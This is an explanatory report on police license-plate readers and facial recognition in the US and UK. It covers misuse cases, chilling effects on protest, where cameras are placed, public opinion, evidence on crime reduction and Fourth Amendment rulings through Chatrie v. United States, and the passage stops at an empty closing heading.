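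A log can contain proof of misuse without anyone noticing it. Police in Katy, Texas, describe their audit trail as "permanent and unalterable," according to KEDT's *Former Katy officer faces charges after allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026). One of their officers allegedly used the system to track his former partner more than 2,000 times over 11 months, or about six times a day.

Critics want a check before the search. Fradella (2026) argues in *The Trouble with Flock Cameras is the Surveillance System's Architecture* that the trouble lies in the system's design and not just in some of its users. Robert Frommer, an attorney at the Institute for Justice, predicts in the institute's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) that the abuse will continue unless police need a warrant. A warrant rule would forbid most searches for private reasons.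 The software would also have to block any search without a verified warrant, because an officer willing to invent a drug investigation could also invent a warrant.

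## Effects on people who are recorded but never stopped

Most drivers in a plate database will never be tracked by a vengeful ex-partner in the police or wrongly stopped, but critics argue that the cameras harm them anyway. In OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), a man who blocks a Flock camera with a sign on a roof rake says, "I don't want to pay to be surveilled."

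Critics fear a *chilling effect*, in which people give up protests and other lawful activities because cameras might record them. They also say that the records give the state power over people, even if no official has used it yet. Defenders reply that nobody has privacy on a public road and that innocent people lose nothing. Peter Bleksley, a former detective, says that face cameras identify "only wanted people", according to GB News' *Facial recognition cameras defended by ex-detective as fear amongst Britons grows*.

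### Do innocent people lose anything?

Anyone may look at a passing car or face, as defenders point out, but their argument also assumes that a camera network does no more than a bystander could, which is much less convincing. A neighbor who sees a car outside a clinic will probably forget it and can't say where it was last Tuesday. Following one car around the clock for 30 days, with two officers on duty at a time, would take 1,440 hours of work, so police could do this to very few people, whereas they can search stored plate reads in seconds.

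The claim that innocent people have nothing to fear also has exceptions. Steven Keener, a criminologist, gives the hypothetical example of a parent who drives past a camera on the way to childcare five days a week but doesn't pass it on the day of a nearby crime. "All of a sudden, are you a suspect?" he asks in WHRO's *Flock cameras in Hampton Roads surveil Black communities more intensely* (2026). The Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion is a real example. Bleksley's point is roughly right about live facial recognition in London, where false alerts are rare, but it doesn't apply to retrospective searches, which can identify anyone in the gallery, or to plate readers, which store a record of every car that passes.

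The critics' claims about deterrence and power need different evidence. Cameras can deter only people who know or suspect that the cameras are there and fear what might follow. The claim about power requires only that the records exist and that some official, now or later, is willing to abuse them. In *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, David Karpa, who studies public support for surveillance, uses the term "ratchet effect" to mean that surveillance systems are hard to dismantle and may be available to whoever governs next. Cutting back is possible, and some American cities have canceled their plate-reader contracts, but a city can't recall copies of its records that other agencies have made.

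### Why better accuracy can increase this harm

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor who wrote *AI Snake Oil* with Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes AI tools that don't work from those that work and still do harm. In a talk reported in Murray's *How to spot real value in AI*, he said that mass surveillance with facial recognition "now works really, really well," which he considers part of the reason it is harmful without the right guardrails.

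Facial recognition software that misses fewer people lets police identify more of those they record, even if it also reduces the risk of wrongful arrest. As a hypothetical example, suppose police film a march of 10,000 people and search for every face. Poor software identifies 3,000 marchers correctly and gives 500 others the wrong name. Better software identifies 9,500 correctly and gets five wrong. The risk of a wrongful arrest falls by 99 percent, but police learn the names of more than three times as many marchers.

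Accurate facial recognition could reassure people who fear a mistaken arrest, but it would not stop someone from misusing or hacking the technology. In the UK government's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, 49 percent worried about false identification and 68 percent worried about misuse or hacking.

Critics who accept this argument disagree about the remedy. Narayanan calls for guardrails, while EFF wants police to stop using face recognition altogether. They disagree partly about whether rules would stop a government that wanted to identify its opponents.

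### Facial recognition at protests

Facial recognition can identify protesters who could once expect to remain anonymous in a large crowd. In early 2024, Indian authorities used it to identify people at farmers' protests and threatened to cancel their passports, according to *An end to privacy*. A Russian civil society group believed that Moscow police had used it to find people who attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Moscow police have also reportedly used it to arrest people who might be on their way to a protest, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests*. The Russian accounts are hard to check, but more accurate software would help the authorities in all three cases.

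Democracies use the technology at protests too. American law enforcement tracks demonstrators with tools that include facial recognition, according to Brookings' *How technology is altering citizen protests* (2025), and immigration officers have scanned protesters with their phone app. Some American students have worn masks and keffiyehs to hide their faces from campus cameras, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes protests*. British police planned to use live facial recognition for protests on May 16, 2026. Big Brother Watch's *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026) predicted that this would "put many people off expressing their views."

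Such predictions are hard to prove in court as well as in research. In 1972 the US Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough to let people challenge an Army surveillance program, as Valeska (2021) recounts in *First Amendment Limitations On Public Disclosure Of Protest Surveillance*.

### What people say they do

The British survey asked whether people would enter a public area if they knew police were using live facial recognition there. Sixty-seven percent said it would make no difference. Seventeen percent said they would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, 4 percent would avoid it completely, and 8 percent would be more willing to go. Members of ethnic minorities were more likely than others to say they might stay away.

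The survey used a random sample, so it is good evidence of what the public thinks, but it is weaker evidence of what people do, because someone who plans to avoid a high street may still need to go there. Many people may also never notice the cameras. Among respondents who had heard of police facial recognition, only 11 percent had seen or heard of its use in their own area.

*What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, a National Policing Institute survey of 1,435 American adults, asked about past behavior instead. In it, 11.6 percent said that worry about the cameras had influenced their route or their decision to make a trip in the previous 12 months. That figure does not distinguish a driver who took a different street from one who skipped a political meeting. It also may not hold for the whole country, because the institute used an opt-in online sample weighted by age, sex and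 race, according to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition*.

### What activists describe

Interviews can show in much more detail how surveillance changes people's lives, though they can't show how common the changes are. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 44 journalists, opposition politicians and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Interviewees censored themselves, avoided people they thought the state was watching and lost trust in colleagues. One Zimbabwean activist had stopped organizing big demonstrations and instead held small ones with trusted friends.

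Other activists keep protesting, but doing so disrupts their daily lives. Mbabazi and Jensen (2026), in *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests*, interviewed 13 Ugandan climate activists, 11 of whom had been arrested or detained over their protests. The activists lived in temporary lodgings so that they had no known address, varied their routines and transport, and gave false personal details.

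In both studies, people feared informers and abduction as well as cameras, so the findings can't show what facial recognition would do by itself or in a less repressive country. A Dutch study is more relevant to democracies. For *How do the increasing use of digital and AI-technology impact protests?*, Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) observed Extinction Rebellion protests in The Hague and interviewed activists, police and others. They found that the technology discouraged protest, but also made some people extremely cautious and others extremely open. Police behavior changed too, and the researchers warn that officers who cover their faces to protect their privacy can look more threatening to protesters.

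Interviews with active protesters may understate the effect of surveillance because they leave out people who were frightened into staying home. But researchers who look for people with experience of surveillance will find more fear than they would in the general population.

Evidence about worship is much weaker. According to ASIS International, a Brooklyn imam said people told him they prayed at home because of a police camera outside the mosque. His account is secondhand, and police had also watched the community in other ways. There seems to be no comparable evidence on whether cameras keep patients away from clinics.

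### What researchers have observed

Murray and colleagues explain that a chilling effect is hard to measure because nobody can know for certain what people would have done without the surveillance. An experiment can address this problem by comparing people under different conditions. Festic, Büchi and colleagues ran one with a representative sample and found that monitoring people's data caused them to censor themselves. But they studied online behavior, and people may react differently to a camera on a pole.

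The largest study of behavior on the street comes from China. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images, then compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests. It also used government purchasing records to identify which cities had facial recognition.

Cities with more facial recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on how many protests a city had. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protests within 200 meters, though some protests appear to have moved 200 to 400 meters away.

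The researchers argue that visible cameras lead people to protest elsewhere, while facial recognition lets the authorities find organizers before a protest grows. If they are right, much of the citywide drop in protests happens because the authorities intervene rather than because people fear being seen. But the study shows only an association, and cities that buy facial recognition may also spend more on police and censorship. China's government also suppresses protest far more than the American or British governments do, so the size of the effect there is little help in predicting the effect in Chicago or London.

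### Where the cameras are

Any such effects will fall hardest on the people cameras record most. In November 2025, a federal judge unsealed the locations of 614 Flock cameras in Hampton Roads, Virginia. *Surveillance Inequality*, by Johnny Finn, Steven Keener and Andrew Baird of Christopher Newport University, compared those locations with census data. According to WHRO, majority-Black census tracts had four times as many cameras as majority-white ones, and high-poverty areas had more than twice as many as low-poverty areas.

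Police say they place cameras where there is more crime. Steve Drew, the police chief in Newport News, said he had limited money and had to put them where violence was more likely. The study is descriptive, so it can't show whether crime explains the whole difference. Keener objects that crime data reflect where police have looked in the past. Residents of these neighborhoods have more of their trips recorded, but they also stand to gain more if the cameras reduce violence.

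Research on other street cameras found a different pattern. *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) used street-view images of ten American cities and found that cameras were almost twice as common in areas where half the residents belonged to minority groups as in areas where a tenth did. *Surveillance camera prevalence and racial diversity in ten US cities*, by Dahir, Sheng and colleagues, looked more closely at race and adjusted for crime. Cameras were most common in racially diverse neighborhoods, while Black neighborhoods had fewer than comparable areas. The number of cameras grew most where white residents moved into mostly nonwhite neighborhoods.

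This doesn't contradict the Hampton Roads finding, because the street-view studies covered all kinds of visible mounted cameras, including private ones. But it shows that a pattern found for police plate readers may not hold for all cameras. Other police placements look more like those in Hampton Roads. In Buffalo, New York, two-thirds of the 41 intersections with police plate readers are in neighborhoods where most residents are people of color, according to Rushton's *License plate readers target minority neighborhoods*.

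London police have used live facial recognition in areas such as Thornton Heath, where 40.1 percent of residents are Black, according to the London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year* (2025). Across the city, 13.5 percent of residents are Black, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to deploy permanent facial recognition tech in Croydon*. The Met says it chooses crime hotspots, but South East Londoner reported that the resulting arrests are distributed differently across the city than offenses are.

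### What the public accepts

Public support depends heavily on the purpose. In the British survey, 64 percent supported police facial recognition and 11 percent opposed it. Even among the 306 people who first said live facial recognition was never acceptable for finding suspects, 54 percent accepted it for murder cases. Respondents were less comfortable with cameras closer to home:

| Place | Share who accept live facial recognition there |
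|---|---|
| Airports | 81% |
| Riots | 79% |
| Protests and demonstrations | 64% |
| Shopping centers and high streets | 61% |
| Near places of worship | 38% |
| Residential streets | 37% |

Many people support the technology and worry about it at the same time. According to GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*, a poll of 2,000 British adults for a biometrics company found that 54 percent agreed that people who had committed no crime should not worry, and 57 percent saw the technology as a step toward a surveillance state, so at least 11 percent agreed with both. Support may be weakening. In the year to June 2026, 77 percent of Londoners supported using live facial recognition to identify violent criminals, down 7 percentage points from a year earlier, according to the London Datastore.

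Americans are more divided about plate readers. According to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*, a YouGov survey of 20,000 people found that 46 percent opposed Flock's cameras in their communities and 38 percent supported them, a reversal from the year before. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 88.3 percent accepted using plate readers to find missing children, but only 17.7 percent accepted using them to monitor protests. The much higher British figure for protests isn't directly comparable, because that survey described police looking for wanted people, not monitoring the protest itself.

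Majority support also doesn't rule out harm to a minority. In 2022, Karpa and a colleague asked 1,000 Americans about a system that could identify people at unauthorized protests. Among those over 60, 51 percent approved, compared with 33 percent of those under 30. Karpa suggests that the younger respondents were more likely to see themselves as targets.

Some people who oppose plate readers don't want them removed. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 54.4 percent of respondents opposed the use of plate readers, but only a third wanted to end existing programs. Another 44.8 percent wanted to keep the programs with new restrictions, and 15.6 percent wanted to leave them as they were.

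## Whether the tools solve or prevent crime

Suppose the plate readers lead the detective to the white van, and she finds the stolen tools inside. Her department can truthfully say that the readers helped solve the burglary, but it can't tell from this whether the case would have been solved anyway. Without the readers, the burglar might have tried to sell the tools at a pawnshop that called the police the next day, or the detective might never have found him.

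Totals, like single stories, don't show what would have happened without the tools. Police *clear* a case when they consider it solved, usually because they have arrested someone. If a department reports that its plate readers helped clear 100 cases in a year, police might have cleared nearly all of those cases without the readers, or hardly any. Likewise, the Met arrested 1,500 people this year after live facial recognition alerts, but it might have found some of them by knocking on their doors.

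### Randomized patrols with plate readers

The most reliable way to test a tool is to assign it to places at random, so that the places with and without it otherwise differ only by chance. Researchers ran two such experiments more than a decade ago, both with license-plate readers mounted on patrol cars.

In *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (2011), Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University randomly chose 15 of 30 hot spots in Alexandria and Fairfax County, Virginia, for patrols with plate readers. The patrols had no detectable effect on auto theft.

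The second experiment followed a special auto-theft unit in Mesa, Arizona, which used readers on some routes and checked plates by hand on others. With the readers, officers checked 8 to 10 times as many plates and got nearly three times as many hits on stolen vehicles, according to Taylor, Koper and Woods (2011), in *Combating Auto Theft in Arizona*. They also recovered more cars and made more arrests, but auto theft didn't fall. A later analysis by the same researchers found that car thefts declined in the weeks after patrols on the routes without readers, according to *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a critique by the libertarian Reason Foundation.

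Neither experiment rules out a modest benefit. The economist Jillian Carr, in *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*, discusses the drawbacks of using small randomized trials to detect deterrence. Suppose each group of 15 hot spots would normally have 40 thefts during a trial. Even if the readers did nothing, the two totals would typically differ by about:

√(40 + 40) ≈ 9

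Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about twice that size, or 18 thefts. If the readers prevented 11 percent of thefts, the difference would average only four or five. To have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 1,200 expected thefts in each group.

### Studies of fixed cameras

Most departments now buy fixed cameras, which monitor a road all day. No one has run a randomized trial of a network of fixed cameras, so researchers compare crime before and after installation or between areas with more and fewer cameras.

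The results often depend on the method. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examined a large fixed network in Charlotte, North Carolina. At first, police seemed to solve more vehicle thefts and robberies where cameras were most common. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the cases, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance, according to the Reason Foundation. In Buffalo, New York, a simple before-and-after comparison showed less violent crime at roadblocks equipped with plate readers, but an analysis that adjusted for the seasons showed more violent crime.

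Atlantic City, New Jersey, was a better place for a test because it is on a barrier island, and police could put readers on every road in and out. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) found that shootings, vehicle thefts and property crime fell after the expansion, but violent crime overall did not. Police also solved a larger share of shootings, though the increase could have been due to chance. The city started another crime-fighting program in the same month, and the study had no comparison city to help separate their effects.

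The strongest study so far is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers. They describe it in City Journal, a magazine published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. They compared 216 agencies that installed fixed license-plate readers between 2017 and 2023 with about 1,800 agencies in places of similar size.

Mourtgos and Adams subtract the general trend from the change in places with cameras. For example, if thefts fall from 1,000 to 800 in a city with cameras and from 1,000 to 900 in similar cities without them, they would attribute only the difference between 900 and 800, or 11 percent, to the cameras. They found roughly this effect on vehicle theft in the first year. Other property crime didn't fall at a similar rate, which makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation.

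The other results were weaker:

- Clearances of vehicle thefts rose by about 16 percent, but the rise began before the cameras were switched on.
- Police didn't recover a detectably larger share of stolen cars, though the typical recovery came about six hours sooner.

Police cleared only 8.2 percent of vehicle thefts nationally in 2023, so even if the cameras caused the whole rise in clearances, about nine in ten thefts would still go unsolved. A plate reader helps recover a car only if the car passes it, the plate is already on a hot list and an officer is free to respond. Owners find many stolen cars themselves, and others turn up abandoned or crashed.

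The early rise in clearances also casts some doubt on the 11 percent figure. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against vehicle theft. That push could itself reduce vehicle theft without changing other property crime, just as the cameras would. Thieves may also have moved to nearby towns without readers, which would make the regional benefit smaller.

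According to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), the company provided the installation records but did not pay for the research. The company also points out that the drop was concentrated where theft had been highest. The cameras may help most there, but places also tend to improve after an unusually bad year without cameras. The 11 percent figure is the best available estimate for plate readers, and it applies to only one crime.

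### Norfolk's 40 percent fall in stolen vehicles

Norfolk, Virginia, installed 172 Flock cameras in 2023. Reported vehicle thefts fell from 1,495 that year to 903 in 2024, and Police Chief Mark Talbot credited the cameras, according to Metcalfe's *Va. city sees crime decline in 2024 as police boost hiring*.

Thefts fell in many other places that year. They were down 15 percent across Virginia, according to HEAT's *2024 Virginia Motor Vehicle Theft Annual Statistics* (2026), and 17 percent nationally, according to Claims Journal's *NICB* (2025). In neighboring Virginia Beach they fell 27 percent, according to the City of Virginia Beach's *VBPD Releases 2024 Crime Data*. If Norfolk had only followed one of these trends, it would still have had more thefts than it did:

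| If Norfolk had followed | Expected thefts in 2024 | Actual thefts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 1,271 | 903 | 368 |
| The United States | 1,241 | 903 | 338 |
| Virginia Beach | 1,091 | 903 | 188 |

About a third to two-thirds of the 592-theft decline was specific to Norfolk, depending on the comparison, and the cameras could account for some of that. Virginia Beach is an imperfect comparison because it also used plate readers, which may have contributed to its own decline.

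Norfolk's thefts were also unusually high to begin with. Police recorded 719 thefts by early October 2021 and 1,226 in the same months of 2022, according to WTKR's *Auto thefts in Norfolk significantly increased from this time last year*. At the 2021 pace, the city would have had about 950 thefts in a year, so the 903 in 2024 were roughly a return to normal.

Much of the surge came from people learning to steal Kias and Hyundais through a social media trend. These made up 509 of the 1,804 vehicles stolen in Norfolk in 2022, and police later gave owners steering-wheel locks, according to 13News Now's *As Kia and Hyundai thefts surge, Norfolk police get proactive*. The manufacturers also updated the cars' software. Nationally, the two makes' share of thefts fell from 21 percent in 2023 to 16 percent in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Vehicle Thefts Declined Nearly 25% Last Year* (2026).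 Applying those shares to the national totals attributes nearly half of the 2024 decline to Kias and Hyundais.

Norfolk's thefts fell 17 percent in 2023, when the national total was still rising slightly. This part of the timing is consistent with the cameras having reduced theft, but the locks also arrived that year, and the city's totals don't distinguish their effects.

Opponents of the cameras can also read too much into a drop in crime. Denver switched off its Flock cameras at the end of March 2026, and auto thefts in April were 29 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026). That doesn't show that the cameras were useless, because the figure covers only one month and thefts had been falling across the country.

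### Facial recognition and violent crime

There is less research on whether facial recognition reduces crime. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It uses differences in when police adopted the technology to compare changes in crime, much as Mourtgos and Adams did. The study found that facial recognition contributed to lower rates of homicide and felony violence, and found no sign that it led to over-policing or widened racial disparities in arrests for violent offenses.

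An earlier study suggests the opposite about race. In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues examined 1,136 cities in 2016, statistically matching those whose police used facial recognition with similar cities whose police didn't. Police use of facial recognition was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people, and so with a wider gap between them.

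The two findings can both be right, because the 2025 study's finding on race concerns only arrests for violent offenses. The studies' designs also have different weaknesses. Data from a single year can't show whether the gap in arrests was already wider before police bought the software. Following cities over time accounts for lasting differences between them, but not for other changes that coincided with the software, such as more detectives or new cameras.

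In the 2025 study, the cities that adopted the technology earliest had the largest reductions in violence, which is hard to explain because the software was much less accurate before the mid-2010s. Those cities had more time to learn how to use it, but their police departments may also have been the most willing to try other new methods.

Both studies measure whether police had the technology, which is a poor guide to how much they used it. Detroit police made about 100 face searches in 2023 and only nine in 2025, after the Robert Williams settlement tightened their rules, according to BridgeDetroit. A yes-or-no measure would treat those two years alike. Even 100 searches a year seem unlikely to noticeably reduce violence in a large city, so a citywide effect would be more believable if the researchers showed that crime fell most where police searched most.

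Neither study measures wrongful arrests, and arresting an innocent person raises the arrest rate as much as arresting the culprit does.

### How many searches produce a lead

Detroit's police department told BridgeDetroit that it doesn't know how many of its searches led to an arrest or conviction. In Scotland, as reported earlier, about 2 percent of searches produced positive matches. That is one of the few figures available, and it doesn't include arrests. A low share isn't necessarily a failure, since a search takes little time and one match in 50 could identify a murderer. But each of the other 49 searches may return faces of innocent people for someone to investigate.

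Records on plate readers are no better. The Norfolk Police Department's public page lists 12,716 hot-list hits and 2,549 searches over 30 days, but not how many led to an arrest or a recovered car. In one Missouri city, officers tied fewer than 3 percent of searches to a criminal case, according to City Journal, so nobody could tell later which searches had helped. Sioux Falls, South Dakota, approved a $168,000 contract for 25 readers, but its police acknowledge that they haven't done the statistical work to link their new technology to crime figures, according to KORN Radio's *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases*.

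### What Flock claims

Flock fills this gap with surveys of its customers. In *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?*, Flock Safety uses an earlier survey, from 2023, to claim that police solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year, with its technology. The company combined the survey with FBI data and used regression to try to separate the cameras' effect from other differences between agencies. Mourtgos and Adams object in City Journal that comparisons like Flock's partly measure how much crime each city had to begin with.

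Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) claims, based on a survey of nearly 700 agencies, that the company's technology assisted in 20 percent of the cases its customers cleared in 2025. Agencies without formal tracking could estimate the percentage, and the result draws on 307 such estimates. Flock used FBI data to give more weight to agencies that cleared more crimes. This keeps small agencies from counting as much as large ones, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. Flock also checked that the agencies that responded were similar in size to its other customers, but they may still have been its most satisfied customers.

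The two claims are also hard to reconcile. Flock estimates that a little over 40 percent of the country's crime occurs in its customers' jurisdictions. If it assisted in 20 percent of the cleared cases there, that would be roughly 8 percent of cleared cases nationwide. The earlier claim, made when Flock had fewer customers, was 10 percent of all reported crime. Police solve fewer than half of reported crimes, so that would be more than 20 percent of cleared cases nationwide.

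The larger problem is that police might have solved an "assisted" case without the tool. In the same survey, 42 percent of 330 agencies reported that Flock was involved in recovering at least half of their stolen vehicles. Police may have recovered many of those cars anyway, which could explain why Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable increase in the share of stolen vehicles recovered.

Flock also estimates that it supported about a million investigations in 2025 and helped find about 10,000 missing people, with a likely range of 8,000 to 19,600. The company describes the investigations figure as a "directional" estimate rather than an audited total. The range for missing people reflects which agencies happened to answer, and doesn't account for people whom police would have found without the cameras.

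### What a convincing evaluation would measure

A city deciding whether to pay for either tool needs to know the cost of each *additional* crime solved:

cost per additional crime solved = total cost / (crimes solved with the tool − crimes solved without it)

If a city spends $300,000 a year on plate readers and the staff time to use them, and credits them with 60 solved crimes, each solved crime appears to cost $5,000. But if police would have solved 45 of the 60 anyway, the readers led to only 15 additional solved crimes, at $20,000 each. The city might do better to hire two detectives for the same money if they would solve 20 additional crimes, at $15,000 each.

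Estimating how many cases police would have solved without the tool requires a fair comparison. A city that can't install all its cameras at once could choose at random which neighborhoods get them first. A police department with more requests for face searches than its analysts can handle could choose by lottery which cases get a search, then compare how many it solved in each group. Such a trial would have to be large, for the same reason the hot-spot experiments were inconclusive, so several cities might need to run it together.

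For every search, including unsuccessful ones, police would also have to record how many names or vehicles it returned, how many people officers questioned or stopped, and how many of those people turned out to have no connection to the crime. These counts matter because two tools could solve crimes at the same cost while one sent officers to ten times as many innocent people.

Results from one department may not apply to another. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, reviewed many tests of plate readers and concluded that their effect depends heavily on how a department uses them. A camera is much less useful in a town where nobody is on duty to answer its alerts.

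## Whether searching plate records requires a warrant

The detective in the hardware-store burglary didn't get a warrant before looking up where four white vans had been. Most American courts would rule that she didn't need one. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures," and judges disagree about whether looking up a car's past locations counts as a search.

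If looking up plate records counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, police generally need a warrant. To get one, they must specify which records they want and show a judge probable cause, which here means a fair probability that the records contain evidence of a crime. If a lookup isn't a search, the Fourth Amendment doesn't limit it, and an officer could look up anyone for any reason unless state law or department policy forbids it.

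Since 1967 the Supreme Court has treated police conduct as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. That test is hard to apply to drivers on a public road, where anyone can see them.

### From car beepers to phone records

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that this wasn't a search, because a car on a public road is in plain view. But it added that "different constitutional principles" might apply if technology made much broader surveillance possible.

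In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled against police who had tracked a car with a GPS device, because they had trespassed on the car to attach it. Five of the nine Justices also thought that long-term tracking would invade a driver's privacy even without a trespass. They reasoned that before GPS, following someone for weeks cost so much that people could reasonably expect police not to do it.

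This reasoning is close to what lawyers call the *mosaic theory*. A passerby may see a driver arrive at a clinic, a mosque or a divorce lawyer's office. A month of such trips, which no single passerby would see, can reveal an illness, a religion and a failing marriage. According to the theory, collecting all the trips can be a search even if observing any one of them is not.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied similar reasoning to phones. Police had obtained records of which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether getting records for a shorter period would be. It stressed that people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, and that police could use the records to trace anyone's past movements, not just those of people they already suspected.

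### What the Court decided in *Chatrie*

The Supreme Court answered the question about shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6 to 3 on June 29, 2026. A man had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019, and police had no suspect. They got a warrant requiring Google to give them anonymous location data for every phone within 150 meters during the hour around the robbery. Google returned data on 19 users. Police asked for another hour of data on nine of them, then for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

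The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected this because even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and because there is no minimum amount of information police must take before the Fourth Amendment applies. If there were a six-hour "grace period," she asked, could an officer request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30? The majority was more concerned that police could choose any few hours from a database of nearly all a person's movements than about how many hours they chose.

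Only five Justices joined that reasoning. Neil Gorsuch, the sixth vote, would have decided the case on the ground that the location data was Chatrie's property. His approach would probably give drivers little protection, because they own neither the plate readers nor the photos.

The Court did not rule on plate readers. It sent the case back to a federal appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. It didn't decide whether prosecutors could use the evidence even if it wasn't, under the *good-faith exception*, which can let courts admit evidence from an illegal search if officers reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. Police can still search location data without a warrant in an emergency.

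### Why both sides cite the same ruling

Police and Flock Safety can cite Kagan's explanation of why *Knotts* didn't apply. She wrote that the beeper in that case followed a car on public roads, whereas a phone follows its owner indoors. A plate reader records only what happens on the road, and only where there is a camera, which supports the company's argument that its photos are isolated snapshots.

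Opponents of warrantless searches can point to nearly everything else in the opinion. Police can search plate records after the fact, as they can phone data, and the records cover everyone who drives past a camera. Drivers can't opt out, because the law requires them to display a plate. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, which represents drivers in several of these lawsuits, says the factors in *Chatrie* fit plate readers "to a T" (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*).

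The disagreement is over whether a court should consider only what police took from the database or everything they could have taken. Under the mosaic theory, three photos are too few to reveal much about anyone's life. Kagan instead considers the whole database, but the one in *Chatrie* recorded a phone's location about 720 times a day. If a plate database is similar enough to that one, police could need a warrant to retrieve even one photo, but if it isn't, they might be free to retrieve hundreds without one.

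### Rulings before *Chatrie*

In *Commonwealth v. Bell* (2024), a state judge in Norfolk, Virginia, refused to let prosecutors use Flock evidence that police had obtained without a warrant, comparing the city's camera network to a GPS tracker. A Virginia appeals court later rejected that reasoning.

A federal judge in the same state reached the opposite result in *United States v. Martin*, a robbery case from 2024. Cameras at a gas station had recorded an Acura, and a Richmond officer used its appearance to look for its plate number in Flock's database. The officer found three images of the defendant's car. The judge held that querying the database was not a search under the Fourth Amendment.

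In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, challenged the city's entire network of 176 cameras rather than the evidence in one criminal case. WHRO (2026) reported that the cameras had photographed Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months and Arrington's 325 times. A federal judge ruled for the city in January 2026, reasoning that the cameras recorded cars only at fixed points on public roads and so did not capture the whole of anyone's movements.

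Flock's chief legal officer said that more than 30 state and federal courts had found that fixed plate readers don't conduct a search, according to GlobeNewswire's *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (2026). That count is the company's, and it predates *Chatrie*. Some judges have found the question hard. In *United States of America v. Lawrence Sturdivant*, a robbery case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, the judge called it "close and difficult."

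The drivers have appealed the Norfolk ruling to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. In April 2026, several groups filed briefs supporting them. EPIC (2026) argued that police can combine plate records with other data to identify people. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation emphasized that the databases pool records of people not suspected of a crime, according to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*. The appeal was still pending in early October. The same court split 7 to 7 in *Chatrie* on whether police had conducted a search, and the Supreme Court later ruled that they had.

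### A month of Melisa Kyle's travels

Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma departed from the earlier rulings on October 1, 2026. In May, Tulsa County deputy Freddie Alaniz had noticed Melisa Kyle's car, which had a California plate. He searched Flock's national database and found more than 50 sightings of the car in several states over the previous month. He then stopped Kyle, questioned her about where she had been, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

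Alaniz had entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the database search. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), he hadn't yet seen a traffic violation when he entered them. In Smalley's account, he had already seen Kyle change lanes without signaling. Even if he had, an unsignaled lane change doesn't justify examining a month of someone's travels.

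Hill held that the database search was unconstitutional and suppressed the evidence from the car, so prosecutors can't use it at trial. She acknowledged that plate readers reveal less than phones do. But she wrote that phones also move through public places, and that plate readers become a constitutional problem when police can "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts over an extended period of time."

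The Norfolk judge in *Bell* required a warrant for some plate searches two years before Hill did, although Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told Smalley that Hill's ruling was the first to do so. Hill's ruling is more important because she could rely on *Chatrie*, but it doesn't bind other judges. By October 7, Oklahoma authorities hadn't said whether they would appeal. Flock expected an appeal and predicted that it would succeed.

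### Other rulings since *Chatrie*

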